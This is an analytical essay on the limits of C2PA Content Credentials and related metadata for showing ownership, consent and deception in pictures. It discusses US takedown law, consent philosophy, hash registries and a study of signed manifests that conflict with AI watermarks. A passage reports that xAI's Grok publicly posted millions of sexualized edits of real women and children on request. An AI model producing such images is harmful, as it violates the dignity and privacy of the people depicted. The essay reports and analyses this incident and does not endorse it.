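Photographers had ways to attach licences to pictures long before Content Credentials. PLUS, a picture-licensing vocabulary, has fields for the licensor, the licensee, the end user, the dates of the licence and any limits on it. In its sample entries, Acme Photography Studio licenses a picture to ABC Advertising Agency for XYZ Jacuzzi Company advertisements in *California Backyard Living Magazine* from April 2007 to March 2008. All the fields are optional, and PLUS warns that the licence information is lost when somebody deletes the metadata.

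With the Creator Assertions Working Group's metadata assertion, a manifest can include full ownership and licence details and protect them from later changes. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Assertions and actions* gives an example, written for an older version of the standard, that includes a copyright notice, a licensor and the usage terms "Not for online publication. Germany OUT". If that picture appears on a German website, readers have good reason to suspect a breach of the terms. But the website may have bought its copy honestly and ignored the terms, which is different from stealing it, or it may have negotiated an exception that the manifest doesn't record.

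These fields are most useful when the owner, or an agency acting for the owner, has filled them in, because they then show whom to ask and what the usual terms are. If the intruder fills them in, he can put his own name under "licensor" and sell licences to customers who believe him. A valid signature doesn't show that he had any rights to license. According to the documentation of Exiv2, a program for reading picture metadata, Adobe's metadata format XMP has fields for a file's legal owner and usage terms but is "not a rights-enforcement mechanism".

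Some fields refer to evidence outside the file. PLUS, for example, has a field for a copyright registration number, which a suspicious customer can look up. If the intruder copied the photographer's number into his version, the customer would find the photographer's name in the register.

JPEG Trust, a draft standard from the international standards body ISO (2025), comes closer to recording an actual licence. It builds on C2PA's manifests and adds a rights assertion, which can describe an agreement between an "assigner" and an "assignee", including its terms. One sample agreement requires a payment of five euros, and another splits royalties between a photographer (75%) and an editor (25%).

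In the theft example, such an assertion could name the photographer as assigner and the magazine as assignee, which would record much of what "stolen" depends on. But it would still be only one side's description of the deal. The five-euro sample has no signature from the assignee and no receipt, so it would look the same if the assignee had never heard of the agreement or had never paid. And because the assertion is part of the file, a burglar who copies the magazine's file also copies the record of the magazine's agreement.

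ISO recommends linking to a web page for rights that change often. This suits licences, which expire and which owners can sometimes cancel. But a reader who follows the link in 2027 will see the 2027 terms, and may be unable to find out what the terms were when the magazine downloaded the picture.

### Permissions for AI use

The Creator Assertions Working Group's training and data-mining assertion records permissions directly. In a 2024 email about the assertion's move from the C2PA standard, Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe described the new group as concerned with "identity, authorship and ownership".

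The Creator Assertions Working Group's 2024 draft covers four uses of a file:

| Use | What it means |
|---|---|
| Data mining | Extracting text or data to find patterns and trends |
| AI inference | Giving the file to a trained model to get a result |
| Generative training | Training a model that can produce new media |
| Other AI training | Training a model that, for example, detects objects |

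Each can be allowed, not allowed or "constrained", which means that permission depends on conditions given in a free-text field. Without further information, readers must treat "constrained" as a refusal. The draft gives the joking example that a file "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'". A person would see at once that this allows mining every day, but a simple program might treat it as a refusal.

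These permissions don't show how anyone obtained the file. The photographer can forbid all four uses and still sell a copy to the magazine, and that copy would contain the same refusal as the intruder's.

Her refusal may still have legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining unless the rightholder has opted out. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) describes machine-readable opt-outs as tools rightholders use to opt out under this article. It separates an opt-out's vocabulary from the means of attaching it to a work and from its enforcement, which depends on the law. The assertion provides a vocabulary and a means of attachment. Whether it counts as an opt-out under Article 4 depends partly on whether the person behind it holds the rights.

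The assertion doesn't establish that the person who fills it in owns the file, and nothing in the 2024 draft requires them to show that they do. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes the older C2PA version as one in which the "creator/owner" grants permission, but the draft says only that the assertion lets "a human actor" provide information. For files with constraints, the draft suggests contacting the "rights holder, author, or signer", who may be three different people.

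The intruder can therefore remove the photographer's manifest, open her picture in another program and mark all four uses as allowed. He has no right to give that permission, so her refusal still stands. But an AI company that finds only his copy will see a valid signature and "allowed", and it may train a model on the picture in good faith.

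## Consent and "non-consensual"

Even genuine permission from the photographer covers only her own rights. The people in her picture rarely own any copyright in it, but they may not have wanted to be photographed, or may have wanted a picture for the family album and not for an advertisement. In ordinary use, a picture is "non-consensual" when somebody made, altered or shared it without the agreement they needed from a person it shows. A newspaper can print a photograph of a minister leaving parliament without the minister's agreement, and hardly anyone would call it non-consensual.

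### What a person agrees to

Suppose Nina lets her boyfriend photograph her undressed. Her consent has several parts, and each can fail while the others hold:

| Part | In Nina's case | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Nina, an adult | Someone else answered from her phone |
| To what | One photograph | He also recorded a video |
| Uses and audience | He may look at it | He shows it to his friends |
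| Information | She knows he will keep it on his phone | His phone copies it to a shared family account |
| Freedom | She could have refused | He had threatened to throw her out |
| Duration | Until she changes her mind | She asks him to delete it, and he doesn't |

Let consent(p, a, g, t) be 1 if person p has a valid agreement in force at time t for act a and audience g, and 0 if not. Then:

non-consensual = a needed p's agreement, and consent(p, a, g, t) = 0

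A form with one box marked "consent" would leave out the act, the audience and the time.

Medical ethicists divide the information part of consent into disclosure, what the doctor tells the patient, and comprehension, what the patient understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that the two can conflict, since a form that lists every serious risk may be so long that patients understand less of it. Some philosophers think a patient who had a fair chance to understand has validly consented anyway. If they are right, a copy of the form would be good evidence that the patient was adequately informed. If consent requires actual understanding, the copy is much weaker evidence, because people can agree to terms they don't understand.

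### A state of mind or a message

Philosophers also disagree about what consent itself is. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty, 2019) describes two main schools. On the Mental View, consent is entirely a matter of what a person wills. On the Behavioral View, the person must express it in some way.

In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) describes people as changing each other's rights and obligations by an exercise of will. Larry Alexander identifies consent with a slightly different attitude, roughly a decision that one has no moral complaint about what the other person does. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) argue that whichever attitude consent is, a person can consent without communicating it.

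Dougherty tests this with a couple, Sid and Sara. Each wants to have sex if the other does, but both are too shy to indicate it. Sid assumes that Sara would refuse if she were unwilling, and they go ahead. On the Mental View the sex is consensual, but Dougherty thinks it isn't, because silence is too ambiguous. His critics object that his view would make someone like Sid as culpable as a man who knows that his partner is unwilling. Dougherty replies that two acts can both be impermissible even if one is far worse, as with stealing a pear and murder, and that the law could treat the two men's acts as separate offences.

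In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger (2019) concludes that communicating consent must ordinarily be enough for consent, even if the person hasn't decided to consent. On the Mental View, by contrast, what you said is just evidence of what you had decided. Bolinger's argument is that consent can guide other people only if they can tell whether you gave it. For example, bystanders have some reason to help you get your mug back if someone took it without permission, but not if you lent it.

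The dispute affects what a record could contain. Suppose Nina uses her own key to sign the statement "this magazine may print this picture". On a communicative view, signing could itself be the act of consent, so the record would contain the consent, not just a report of it. On the Mental View, the signature is only evidence of consent, and the record would be the same whether Nina had decided to allow publication or had tapped the button believing that it deletes the picture. Dougherty has defended a combined view, on which high-stakes consent needs both the decision and its communication. On that view, the record could contain the communication but not the decision.

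On all of these views, a signature alone can't establish consent, because nobody may have forced or deceived the person who consents. If a man stood behind Nina and threatened her, the signed data wouldn't show it. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that no single phenomenon has the special role of turning prohibitions into permissions. If so, people who design a consent record would first have to decide which kind of consent it should record.

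### Three separate permissions

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. "Affirmative" and "authorization" suggest that the person has to do something, while "conscious" and "voluntary" describe a state of mind. The definition therefore seems closest to the combined view.

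With intimate pictures, people can give or refuse permission at three stages:

| Stage | What the person might allow | What a manifest might record |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing | A private picture by a partner | "Created", with the device and time |
| Editing | Softer lighting, but no change to her body | "Edited", perhaps with the region or the use of AI |
| Publishing | Sending it to one friend, or posting it for anyone | "Published", if a program adds the entry |

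Under the Act, a person's consent to the creation of an intimate picture does not establish consent to its publication, and neither does showing or sending it to someone. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society compares this to telling a financial adviser about one's money. The client has trusted the adviser with the information but has not agreed to let the adviser pass it on.

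The Act creates separate crimes for genuine pictures and for "digital forgeries", which are realistic intimate images of identifiable people, made or altered with software. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent to publication. For genuine pictures of adults, they must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that someone made or obtained the picture in circumstances where the person in it could reasonably expect privacy. The definition of this second crime doesn't use the word "consent".

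Both crimes also require that the person didn't voluntarily expose what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, that the picture isn't a matter of public concern, and that publication caused harm or the publisher meant it to. A manifest has no standard entry for any of these conditions, though its coordinates might help a little with the question of privacy, since they could place the camera in somebody's home.

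### A former partner posts a real photograph

Nina's boyfriend photographs her in March with a phone that signs its pictures. She agrees to the photo on condition that nobody else sees it. They separate, and in August he posts the file on a forum. The manifest accurately records the phone model, the time and one action, "created".

In another history, Nina decides in July to start selling pictures of herself and asks him to post this one for her. He posts the same file on the same forum at the same minute. The two histories are a same-record pair because their records are identical but the publication was non-consensual only in the first. If his program had added a "published" entry, it would have added the same one in both.

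An accurate credential can even make things worse for Nina. Without one, she could tell her employer that the picture is an AI fake, and the employer might believe her. A valid capture signature makes that claim much less plausible.

It could also help her in court, because prosecutors have to choose between the crime for genuine pictures and the one for forgeries. For some offences, this affects the maximum sentence. Someone who threatens to publish a genuine intimate picture of an adult can get up to two years in prison, against 18 months for a forgery. But the signature wouldn't prove that the former boyfriend posted the picture, and if his phone was a Pixel 10, its certificate wouldn't show which phone took the picture.

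### The Grok pictures

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

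Their newspaper, The New York Times, had one AI model find the pictures that contained women and another judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample. The European organization AI Forensics, in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), collected its own, slightly earlier:

| Count | Pictures examined | Dates | Finding |
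|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualized pictures of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December – 8 January | 65% were sexualized pictures of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December – 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH, for example, included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its sample contained 12,995 sexualized pictures, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and CCDH scaled this up to Grok's whole output over the 11 days:

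12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The same method turns the 101 sexualized pictures of children in the sample into more than 23,000.

CCDH counted sexualized pictures and did not try to count non-consensual ones. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine who had consented. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, nevertheless calls all 3 million "non-consensual". Some of the pictures may have shown invented people, or users who had asked for pictures of themselves.

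There is good evidence that a great many of the people pictured hadn't consented. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, where a stranger would ask to have someone's photograph altered. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who told Grok to delete a picture of her because she hadn't given permission. Children can't validly consent to sexualized pictures of themselves. This evidence comes from the surrounding posts, the objections and the subjects' apparent ages. The pictures' style and the fact that AI made them don't show who agreed.

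### A correct AI label

Some companies, including OpenAI, already attach Content Credentials to AI pictures. Supported ChatGPT images carry them along with invisible watermarks, according to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*. Suppose every Grok picture had also carried a credential that named the original photograph as an ingredient and recorded that a generative model had edited it. The credential would have been correct both for the picture of the woman who objected and for the Grok image of Musk in a bikini that he shared himself, which set off the rush on 31 December.

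*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to verify images and videos, concludes that knowing a picture is synthetic, or even which tool made it, "says little about permission". It recommends that a complaint about rights identify the affected person, the operation, the material involved, the stage at which it happened and the institutional context. A manifest can help identify the operation and the material. If the original photograph has an identity assertion, a viewer may also learn whom to ask about permission, but not whether it was given.

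The label can still stop viewers from believing that the woman really posed for the picture, but it doesn't give her back control over how strangers depict her body. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain't Gonna Stop Deepfakes* reports that Alex Bores, a New York politician who promotes C2PA as an answer to deepfakes, accepts that a clearly labelled fake can still have consequences for its victim.

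A visible label might even help the publisher in court. A picture counts as a digital forgery under the Act only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't tell it from an authentic one. A defendant could argue that nobody would mistake a picture marked "AI-generated" for a photograph. Prosecutors could answer that the test concerns how realistically the picture shows the person, and that otherwise anyone could escape the law by adding a caption. The prosecutors' reading seems to fit the Act's purpose better, but the wording also allows the defendant's.

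Many of the Grok pictures probably fall outside the Act for another reason. The Act's definition of an intimate picture comes from a 2022 statute that covers nudity and sexual acts, so a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini wouldn't qualify. AI Forensics argues that such laws are too narrow, citing an AI edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Such an edit can be non-consensual in the everyday sense even if a court wouldn't call it intimate.

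X limited Grok's image features to paying users on 8 January and later said that it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that these limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. The Act's criminal provisions cover publication and certain threats, so a man who turns a woman's photograph into a sexual picture without her consent and keeps it to himself hasn't committed the offence of publishing it.

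### Forty-eight hours

The Act also lets people get pictures removed without going to court. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to accept removal requests from the person in an intimate picture or someone acting for them. The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), explains that this applies broadly to websites, apps and services that host material from their users. A valid request must contain:

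1. a signature
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture
3. a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant details
4. contact information

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

The request doesn't have to include a manifest, and a valid manifest doesn't excuse the platform from acting. The statement that matters comes from the person in the picture, and the file doesn't contain one in either of Nina's two histories. She would send a request in the first history and have no reason to send one in the second.

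The person's statement could also be false. Civil-liberties groups warned before the Act passed that people would use it to suppress lawful material. Platforms have little reason to refuse such requests, because the Act protects them if they remove a lawful picture in good faith but exposes them to penalties if they leave an unlawful one up. Supporters can reply that a picture may reach thousands of people while a platform investigates, and that the platform can restore a picture it wrongly removed.

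The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. On the day the duty took effect, the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) announced a complaints website and warned of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. Newsroom America reported the next day that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC intends to enforce the law "vigorously", according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the Act, reports the first seizures of web domains under it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*.

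In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report platforms that had ignored their removal requests for 48 hours. The letters and seizures show that the government is using the Act, but not how often a request gets a picture removed. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so outsiders can't easily work out a success rate.

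### Model releases

Photographers have recorded consent for much longer. A model release is a document in which a person permits certain uses of a picture of them, often in return for a fee. Picture agencies generally want one before they license a recognizable face for advertising. IPTC's photo metadata standard includes several fields for releases, which it takes from PLUS:

| Field | Contents |
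|---|---|
| Model release status | None, not applicable, unlimited, or limited or incomplete |
| Model release ID | A reference number for each release |
| Minor model age disclosure | The age of the youngest person shown, in bands from "14 or under" to "25 or over", or unknown |

These are the closest thing to a consent record in common use, and a manifest can include them through the Creator Assertions Working Group's metadata assertion.

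The four values for release status are very broad. "None" covers a woman who refused to sign, a woman nobody asked and a woman who agreed aloud but signed nothing. "Limited or incomplete" covers a photograph of four friends on a beach if only three have signed, or if all four signed but excluded advertisements for alcohol. "Unlimited" comes closest to recording consent, but a man who signed an unlimited release for a stock photograph might be horrified to see his face in an advertisement for HIV treatment. People could reasonably disagree about whether he had consented to that.

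The photographer or an agency fills in the fields, and the model doesn't sign them. This works fairly well for an established agency, because it keeps the releases, checks them and would lose customers if it invented them. The release ID also lets a customer ask to see the document. The fields would be useless to Nina, because the photographer is her former partner. He could enter "unlimited" before posting the picture, and the manifest would contain a signed record of her consent that she had never seen.

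C2PA's privacy rules have a similar gap. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) explains that the specifications call for systems to let creators and publishers opt in. The person in front of the camera is often neither the creator nor the publisher.

### Withdrawal after signing

Even a perfect record of consent can go out of date. Suppose Nina did agree to publication in March, and that the manifest contained a genuine statement from her. If tₛ is the time of signing and t is a later time, then:

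consent(p, a, g, tₛ) = 1 does not imply consent(p, a, g, t) = 1

If a woman withdraws her consent in June, a manifest signed in March stays the same. A program could add a new manifest that mentions the withdrawal, but only to the copy it has open. Copies already on other people's computers would keep the old one. Revoking the signer's certificate would only warn people about the signing key, not tell them that she had withdrawn her consent.

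Withdrawing consent isn't always effective, either, because a commercial release may rule it out by contract. Under EU data-protection law, people who have consented to the use of their personal data can withdraw that consent at any time, but this doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. So the same picture on the same website could be lawful in May and unlawful in July if the person withdrew consent in June. If Hurd is right that people can revoke consent by will alone, the withdrawal may leave no trace until the person tells someone.

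### A list of refusals

StopNCII, a free service run by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, doesn't depend on anything attached to the picture. It lets adults register intimate pictures of themselves that they don't want online:

1. The person selects the picture on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device computes a hash of it.
3. The device sends the hash to StopNCII, and the picture stays where it is.
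4. Participating platforms compare the hash with pictures that their users upload.
5. If there is a match, the platform checks the picture against its own rules and can block or remove it.

X is one of the companies that use these hashes, according to AI Forensics. For pictures of people under 18, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US has a similar free service called Take It Down, which is separate from the Act. Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted* reports that in October 2026 the FTC accused a company of charging victims of blackmail over sexual pictures between $1,499 and $20,000 for help that it often didn't provide.

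Changing one pixel would defeat a list of hashes like C2PA's hard binding, so registries for pictures use perceptual hashes, a kind of fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. If d counts the bits in which two hashes differ and k is a threshold, then:

x matches y if d(hash(x), hash(y)) ≤ k

PDQ, a perceptual hash published by Facebook, has 256 bits. Facebook recommends treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in no more than 31 bits. A higher threshold would detect more altered copies but also mistakenly match more unrelated pictures.

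The registry handles withdrawal much better than a manifest does. Nina can register the picture months after the phone signed it, and platforms will compare her hash with anything people upload from then on, whether or not the uploaded copy still has its manifest. The registry also avoids most of the detail about acts and audiences, because she only has to refuse all publication on these platforms. If she wanted to allow one copy on her own subscription page and block the rest, the hash couldn't distinguish them, just as it couldn't distinguish the magazine's copy of a photograph from the intruder's.

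The lack of a match means very little. The person may not know the picture exists, the website may not participate, or someone may have cropped the picture heavily enough to change its hash. The system also works poorly against a tool like Grok, which can make a new picture, with a new hash, every time a stranger asks. Nina can register the photograph from March as soon as she fears her former partner will post it, but not an AI edit she has never seen.

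## Presentation to an audience and "deceptive"

A picture can deceive people even if its owner and everyone in it agreed to its publication. It deceives only when somebody shows it to an audience and someone in that audience forms a false belief. Pictures often reach their audiences after the last program has signed the file.

### Accounts of deception

In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan list four things a deceiver can do to another person's beliefs:

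| Effect on the person | Example with a picture |
|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief | A landlord advertises a flat with a photograph of the neighbour's pool, and a tenant thinks the flat has one |
| Keeps a false belief | The tenant already thought so, and the photograph stops him from asking |
| Loses a true belief | A mayor says that a genuine photograph of him taking cash is an AI fake, and a voter stops believing it |
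| Fails to acquire a true belief | An estate agent crops out the motorway behind a house |

A deceiver can produce each effect by acting or by failing to act, which makes eight kinds of deception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Mahon counts only the first two effects as deceiving, because a person can lack a true belief without having a false one.

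Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. Thomas Carson holds that people can mislead others unintentionally but can only deceive them on purpose. Most writers agree that deceiving, unlike lying, requires success, so a liar whom nobody believes has deceived nobody. If s is the person who shows a picture x to a viewer v, and p is a statement, the two ideas are roughly these:

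s misled v = s showed x to v, and v came to believe p as a result, and p is false

s deceived v = s misled v, and s believed that p was false, and s meant v to believe p

American consumer law is closer to the first idea. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whatever the seller intended.

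Whether a picture tends to mislead people depends on who sees it. In March 2023 a man in the Chicago area used the AI program Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. He posted it in a Facebook group for AI art, whose members knew it was AI-generated. Other people passed it on, and many viewers on Twitter took the same picture for a photograph.

Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) considers true statements that mislead. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw him happy and healthy the day before, but knows that a truck killed him shortly afterwards. If the visitor truthfully tells her only how he was yesterday, she will wrongly believe that he is still well. Saul doesn't count this as a lie, but she argues that misleading people is not, in general, morally better than lying to them.

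People can also mislead an audience with a genuine photograph by using an accurate record of one moment to suggest something false about another. A validator can confirm that the record is intact, but it has no information about what the audience will conclude.

### One photograph, two captions

At eight in the morning, a woman photographs two hundred people queuing outside a bank. Her phone signs the picture with the correct time and place. The people are coin collectors waiting for the bank to start selling a commemorative coin.

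In one possible history, she posts the picture with the caption "Collectors queue for the new coin". In another, she posts it at the same minute, from the same account, with the caption "Customers rush to withdraw their savings". The social network displays the caption beside the picture but doesn't write it into the file, so the manifest is the same in both histories. She deceives people only in the second, which makes the two histories a same-record pair for whether her use of the picture is deceptive.

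Both captions could also appear on the same day if a stranger copied her picture and posted it with the false caption. The two copies would be identical, like the magazine's copy and the intruder's. "Deceptive" therefore describes a particular showing of a picture, not the file.

The accurate credential could even make the false caption more convincing. A sceptical reader who checks it will learn that the photograph is genuine and recent and that the phone was outside that bank. Those facts fit a run on the bank as well as they fit a coin sale.

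Including the caption in the record wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose she writes only "The queue outside the bank this morning", which is true. This will mislead nobody on a coin collectors' forum, but on a page where local people are discussing rumours that the bank is about to fail, many readers will think a run has started. Whether she has deceived them or only misled them depends on whether she knew about the rumours and wanted to encourage them.

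Anyone can phone the bank to ask why the people were queuing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend connecting C2PA to fact-checking services and to the original sources of files, which would make such inquiries easier. A fact-checker can examine the caption and the picture together, which a validator can't do because it examines only the file.

A deceiver can also do much of the preparation before the media is signed, by staging a scene or making an edit that changes the meaning. But an image of a staged bribe deceives nobody on a poster for a training course, and becomes deceptive when someone presents it as showing a real bribe.

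### The BBC's video from Haiti

In early March 2024 armed gangs stormed a prison in Haiti. BBC News covered the violence with a video of a gunfight in a cemetery, which it also used on 4 March to help launch its own version of Content Credentials. Marcus (2024) explained in *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* that the BBC combined a C2PA signature with notes on its journalists' checks because many pictures reach the newsroom from devices that don't support C2PA. The journalists compare locations and weather, examine metadata and search for other copies online.

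A note under the video described some of this work. According to PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024), the note explained how staff had geolocated the video (matched the scene to a place on the map) and said that the video had not appeared online before.

Both findings may have been right about the pictures, but part of the sound came from elsewhere. According to a correction dated 28 March in BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, a social media user had taken some of the gunfire from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted that passage and updated its commentary.

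Published accounts differ on when the BBC learned that someone had added the gunfire. Lemos reports in *Content Credentials Technology Verifies Image, Video Authenticity* that the BBC determined this before it signed the video. The BBC's correction contradicts this order. It refers to gunfire in the original video and adds that the problem "has since been drawn to our attention". The BBC's version is more believable because it had no obvious reason to invent its own mistake. Lemos may have been describing a corrected version that the BBC signed later.

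The BBC's wording also fits the account of outside analysts, who identified the added gunfire themselves. Neal Krawetz, one of Golaszewski's co-authors, wrote about the case on his blog on 8 March, nearly three weeks before the correction. Critics also accuse the BBC of replacing the video three times within 48 hours, without notice, and of removing the earlier manifests. The BBC neither confirmed nor denied this in its correction, which doesn't mention how many versions there were. If the critics are right, people who downloaded the latest version could not have learned from its manifest that the BBC had published others.

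Marcus described the feature as "a limited trial" on the day of the launch, so critics are wrong to say that the BBC began to call it a pilot only after the mistake.

According to Lemos, the credential named BBC News Lab as the video's origin. BBC News Lab was the origin of the signed file, but the footage came from TikTok. The BBC also embedded its account of the checks. The reported contents did not include the older video or the user's edit. The BBC didn't know about the edit, so it could hardly have recorded it. If the file arrived without a manifest, as Marcus's description suggests, the signed history began in the newsroom.

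Neither reported check would necessarily have exposed the problem, because knowing where the pictures were taken doesn't show where the sound came from. The note still had some value because the BBC had described its checks, so outsiders could see what it had relied on and look for something it had missed. They could have learned much less from an unexplained "verified" label.

On Carson's view, the BBC misled its viewers but did not deceive them, because it evidently thought the gunfire was genuine. The social media user may have wanted people to believe that the cemetery sounded like that, or may only have wanted a more dramatic clip. A BBC editor who knew about the added sound could have published the same file, signed with the same account of the checks, so the manifest can't be used to distinguish an honest mistake from deception.

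Marcus summed up the thinking behind the feature in a heading, "If you know how it's made, you can trust what it says". The photograph of the bank is a counterexample, since readers can know exactly how the phone made it and still believe a false caption. The BBC has been more careful elsewhere. According to *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, a European Broadcasting Union report by Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025), the BBC has emphasized that provenance metadata can help audiences assess where content came from but cannot confirm that it is true.

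### Captions that a record can refute

Credentials are much more useful when the caption makes a claim about something that the manifest records, such as the date. During the same unrest in Haiti, people shared a video of a gang member apparently eating human flesh. Eurovision Social Newswire's *Video purporting to show Haitian gang member engaging in ‘cannibalism’* reports that a reverse image search found a longer version from November 2021, so the video was at least two years older than the events it was supposed to show. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* gives a similar example, in which someone uses a ten-year-old video of electoral fraud in another country as proof of fraud in a current election.

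A trustworthy time-stamp from 2021 could have made the search for the Haiti video unnecessary. As with the photograph of the collapsed bridge, a file signed before an event can't show that event.

A manifest can also contradict a claim about how a picture was made, as when someone posts a picture as an untouched photograph but its digital source type marks it as AI output or a partly synthetic composite. The record is normally more credible than the poster, because an AI company has little reason to label a genuine photograph as its own product. The label is weaker evidence if someone would benefit from discrediting the picture, since running a genuine photograph through an AI tool could produce the same label.

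The contradiction shows that his caption is probably false, but not that he knew it was. He may have copied the picture from a friend and never opened the credential. If several people point out the AI label and he leaves the caption unchanged, an honest mistake becomes much harder to believe. That evidence comes from the record together with his behaviour after posting.

None of this works unless the manifest includes the relevant fact. A program or its user may leave out the AI origin, and the signature will still be valid.

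### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested pictures whose manifest and invisible watermark contradict each other. Programs check the two separately, so a picture can pass one check as a human edit and the other as the output of an AI model. The researchers call the conflict an "Integrity Clash" and such a picture an "authenticated fake".

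The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open AI model, after turning off its built-in watermark. For most of the tests, they then added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in a picture. A detector reads the bits and counts how many match the expected pattern. The researchers treated the watermark as present if more than 75% matched, which is more than 192 bits. In a picture with no watermark, about 128 should match by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above chance. The unmarked pictures stayed well below it, with an average match of 50.2%.

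The researchers attached one of two manifests to the picture. An honest one recorded that the AI model had created it. A misleading one recorded only that a photo editor had edited it. They signed both manifests with the same key.

Some pictures also went through ordinary handling before the researchers attached the misleading manifest. They compressed one set, cropped and resized another, and put a third through a simulated screenshot. The watermark survived every time, with at least 90% of the bits matching in each picture. The full test had seven sets of 500 pictures, which fall into four groups:

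| Watermark | Manifest | Pictures | Result of checking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500 | No information |
| AI | None | 500 | AI origin, with no manifest to compare |
| AI | States the AI origin | 500 | The two agree |
| AI | Records only an edit | 2,000 | Conflict |

The combined check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly. A check of the manifest alone would have flagged the 2,000 misleading ones only for their unrecognized certificates.

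To see what an ordinary viewer would learn, the researchers submitted one of the AI pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for reading manifests. The website showed no credential when the picture had no manifest, identified it as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest, and showed a human edit and no sign of AI when it had the misleading one. It did warn that it didn't recognize the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. Nemecek and colleagues say a trusted certificate would remove this warning but leave the conflict undetected.

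A signature protects a misleading statement from alteration just as well as an honest one, so these results did not require breaking any cryptography.

Nemecek and colleagues' manifests differ in the actions and programs they name, as well as in the single omitted field that the paper describes as the difference. In the set without further handling, nobody had edited the pictures, so the misleading manifest was partly false as well as incomplete.

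Their discussion includes a more realistic case, in which someone opens a watermarked AI picture in Photoshop, edits it lightly and exports it with a credential for the edit. Every entry in the credential may be true, as in Saul's example of the dying woman. The entries don't contradict the watermark, because people can edit AI pictures. But viewers are likely to infer that a person made the picture, and that inference conflicts with the watermark.

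A validator that checked both signals could warn viewers about this, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that it would need only a manifest checker and a watermark detector, which already exist. However, the perfect score came from a test under favorable conditions. The researchers used a single, very robust watermark, which they had added themselves, and knew which bits to expect. They tested no signed photographs from real cameras, so the results don't show how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine picture. A public validator would also need to detect the watermarks of many AI companies. If a weaker watermark didn't survive cropping or compression, the validator would have only the misleading manifest to check.

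When the check does find a conflict, it doesn't show which signal is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which attackers both removed and transplanted watermarks. A politician's supporters might therefore be able to add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph of him taking a bribe, then use the conflict as evidence that the photograph is fake.

The check also can't detect whether an AI-generated picture is used to deceive. An illustrator could retouch an AI picture in a program that doesn't record the picture's origin, then post it with the caption "Made with AI". The file would meet the researchers' definition of an authenticated fake, even though she had told her audience the truth.

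## Whether more fields would close the gap

The standard assertions leave out consent, legal title and the purpose of a picture. But companies can define their own assertions, and Kaye and Dixon note that others can then adopt them. A group of picture agencies could therefore agree to use an assertion for consent and title.

### A consent-and-title assertion

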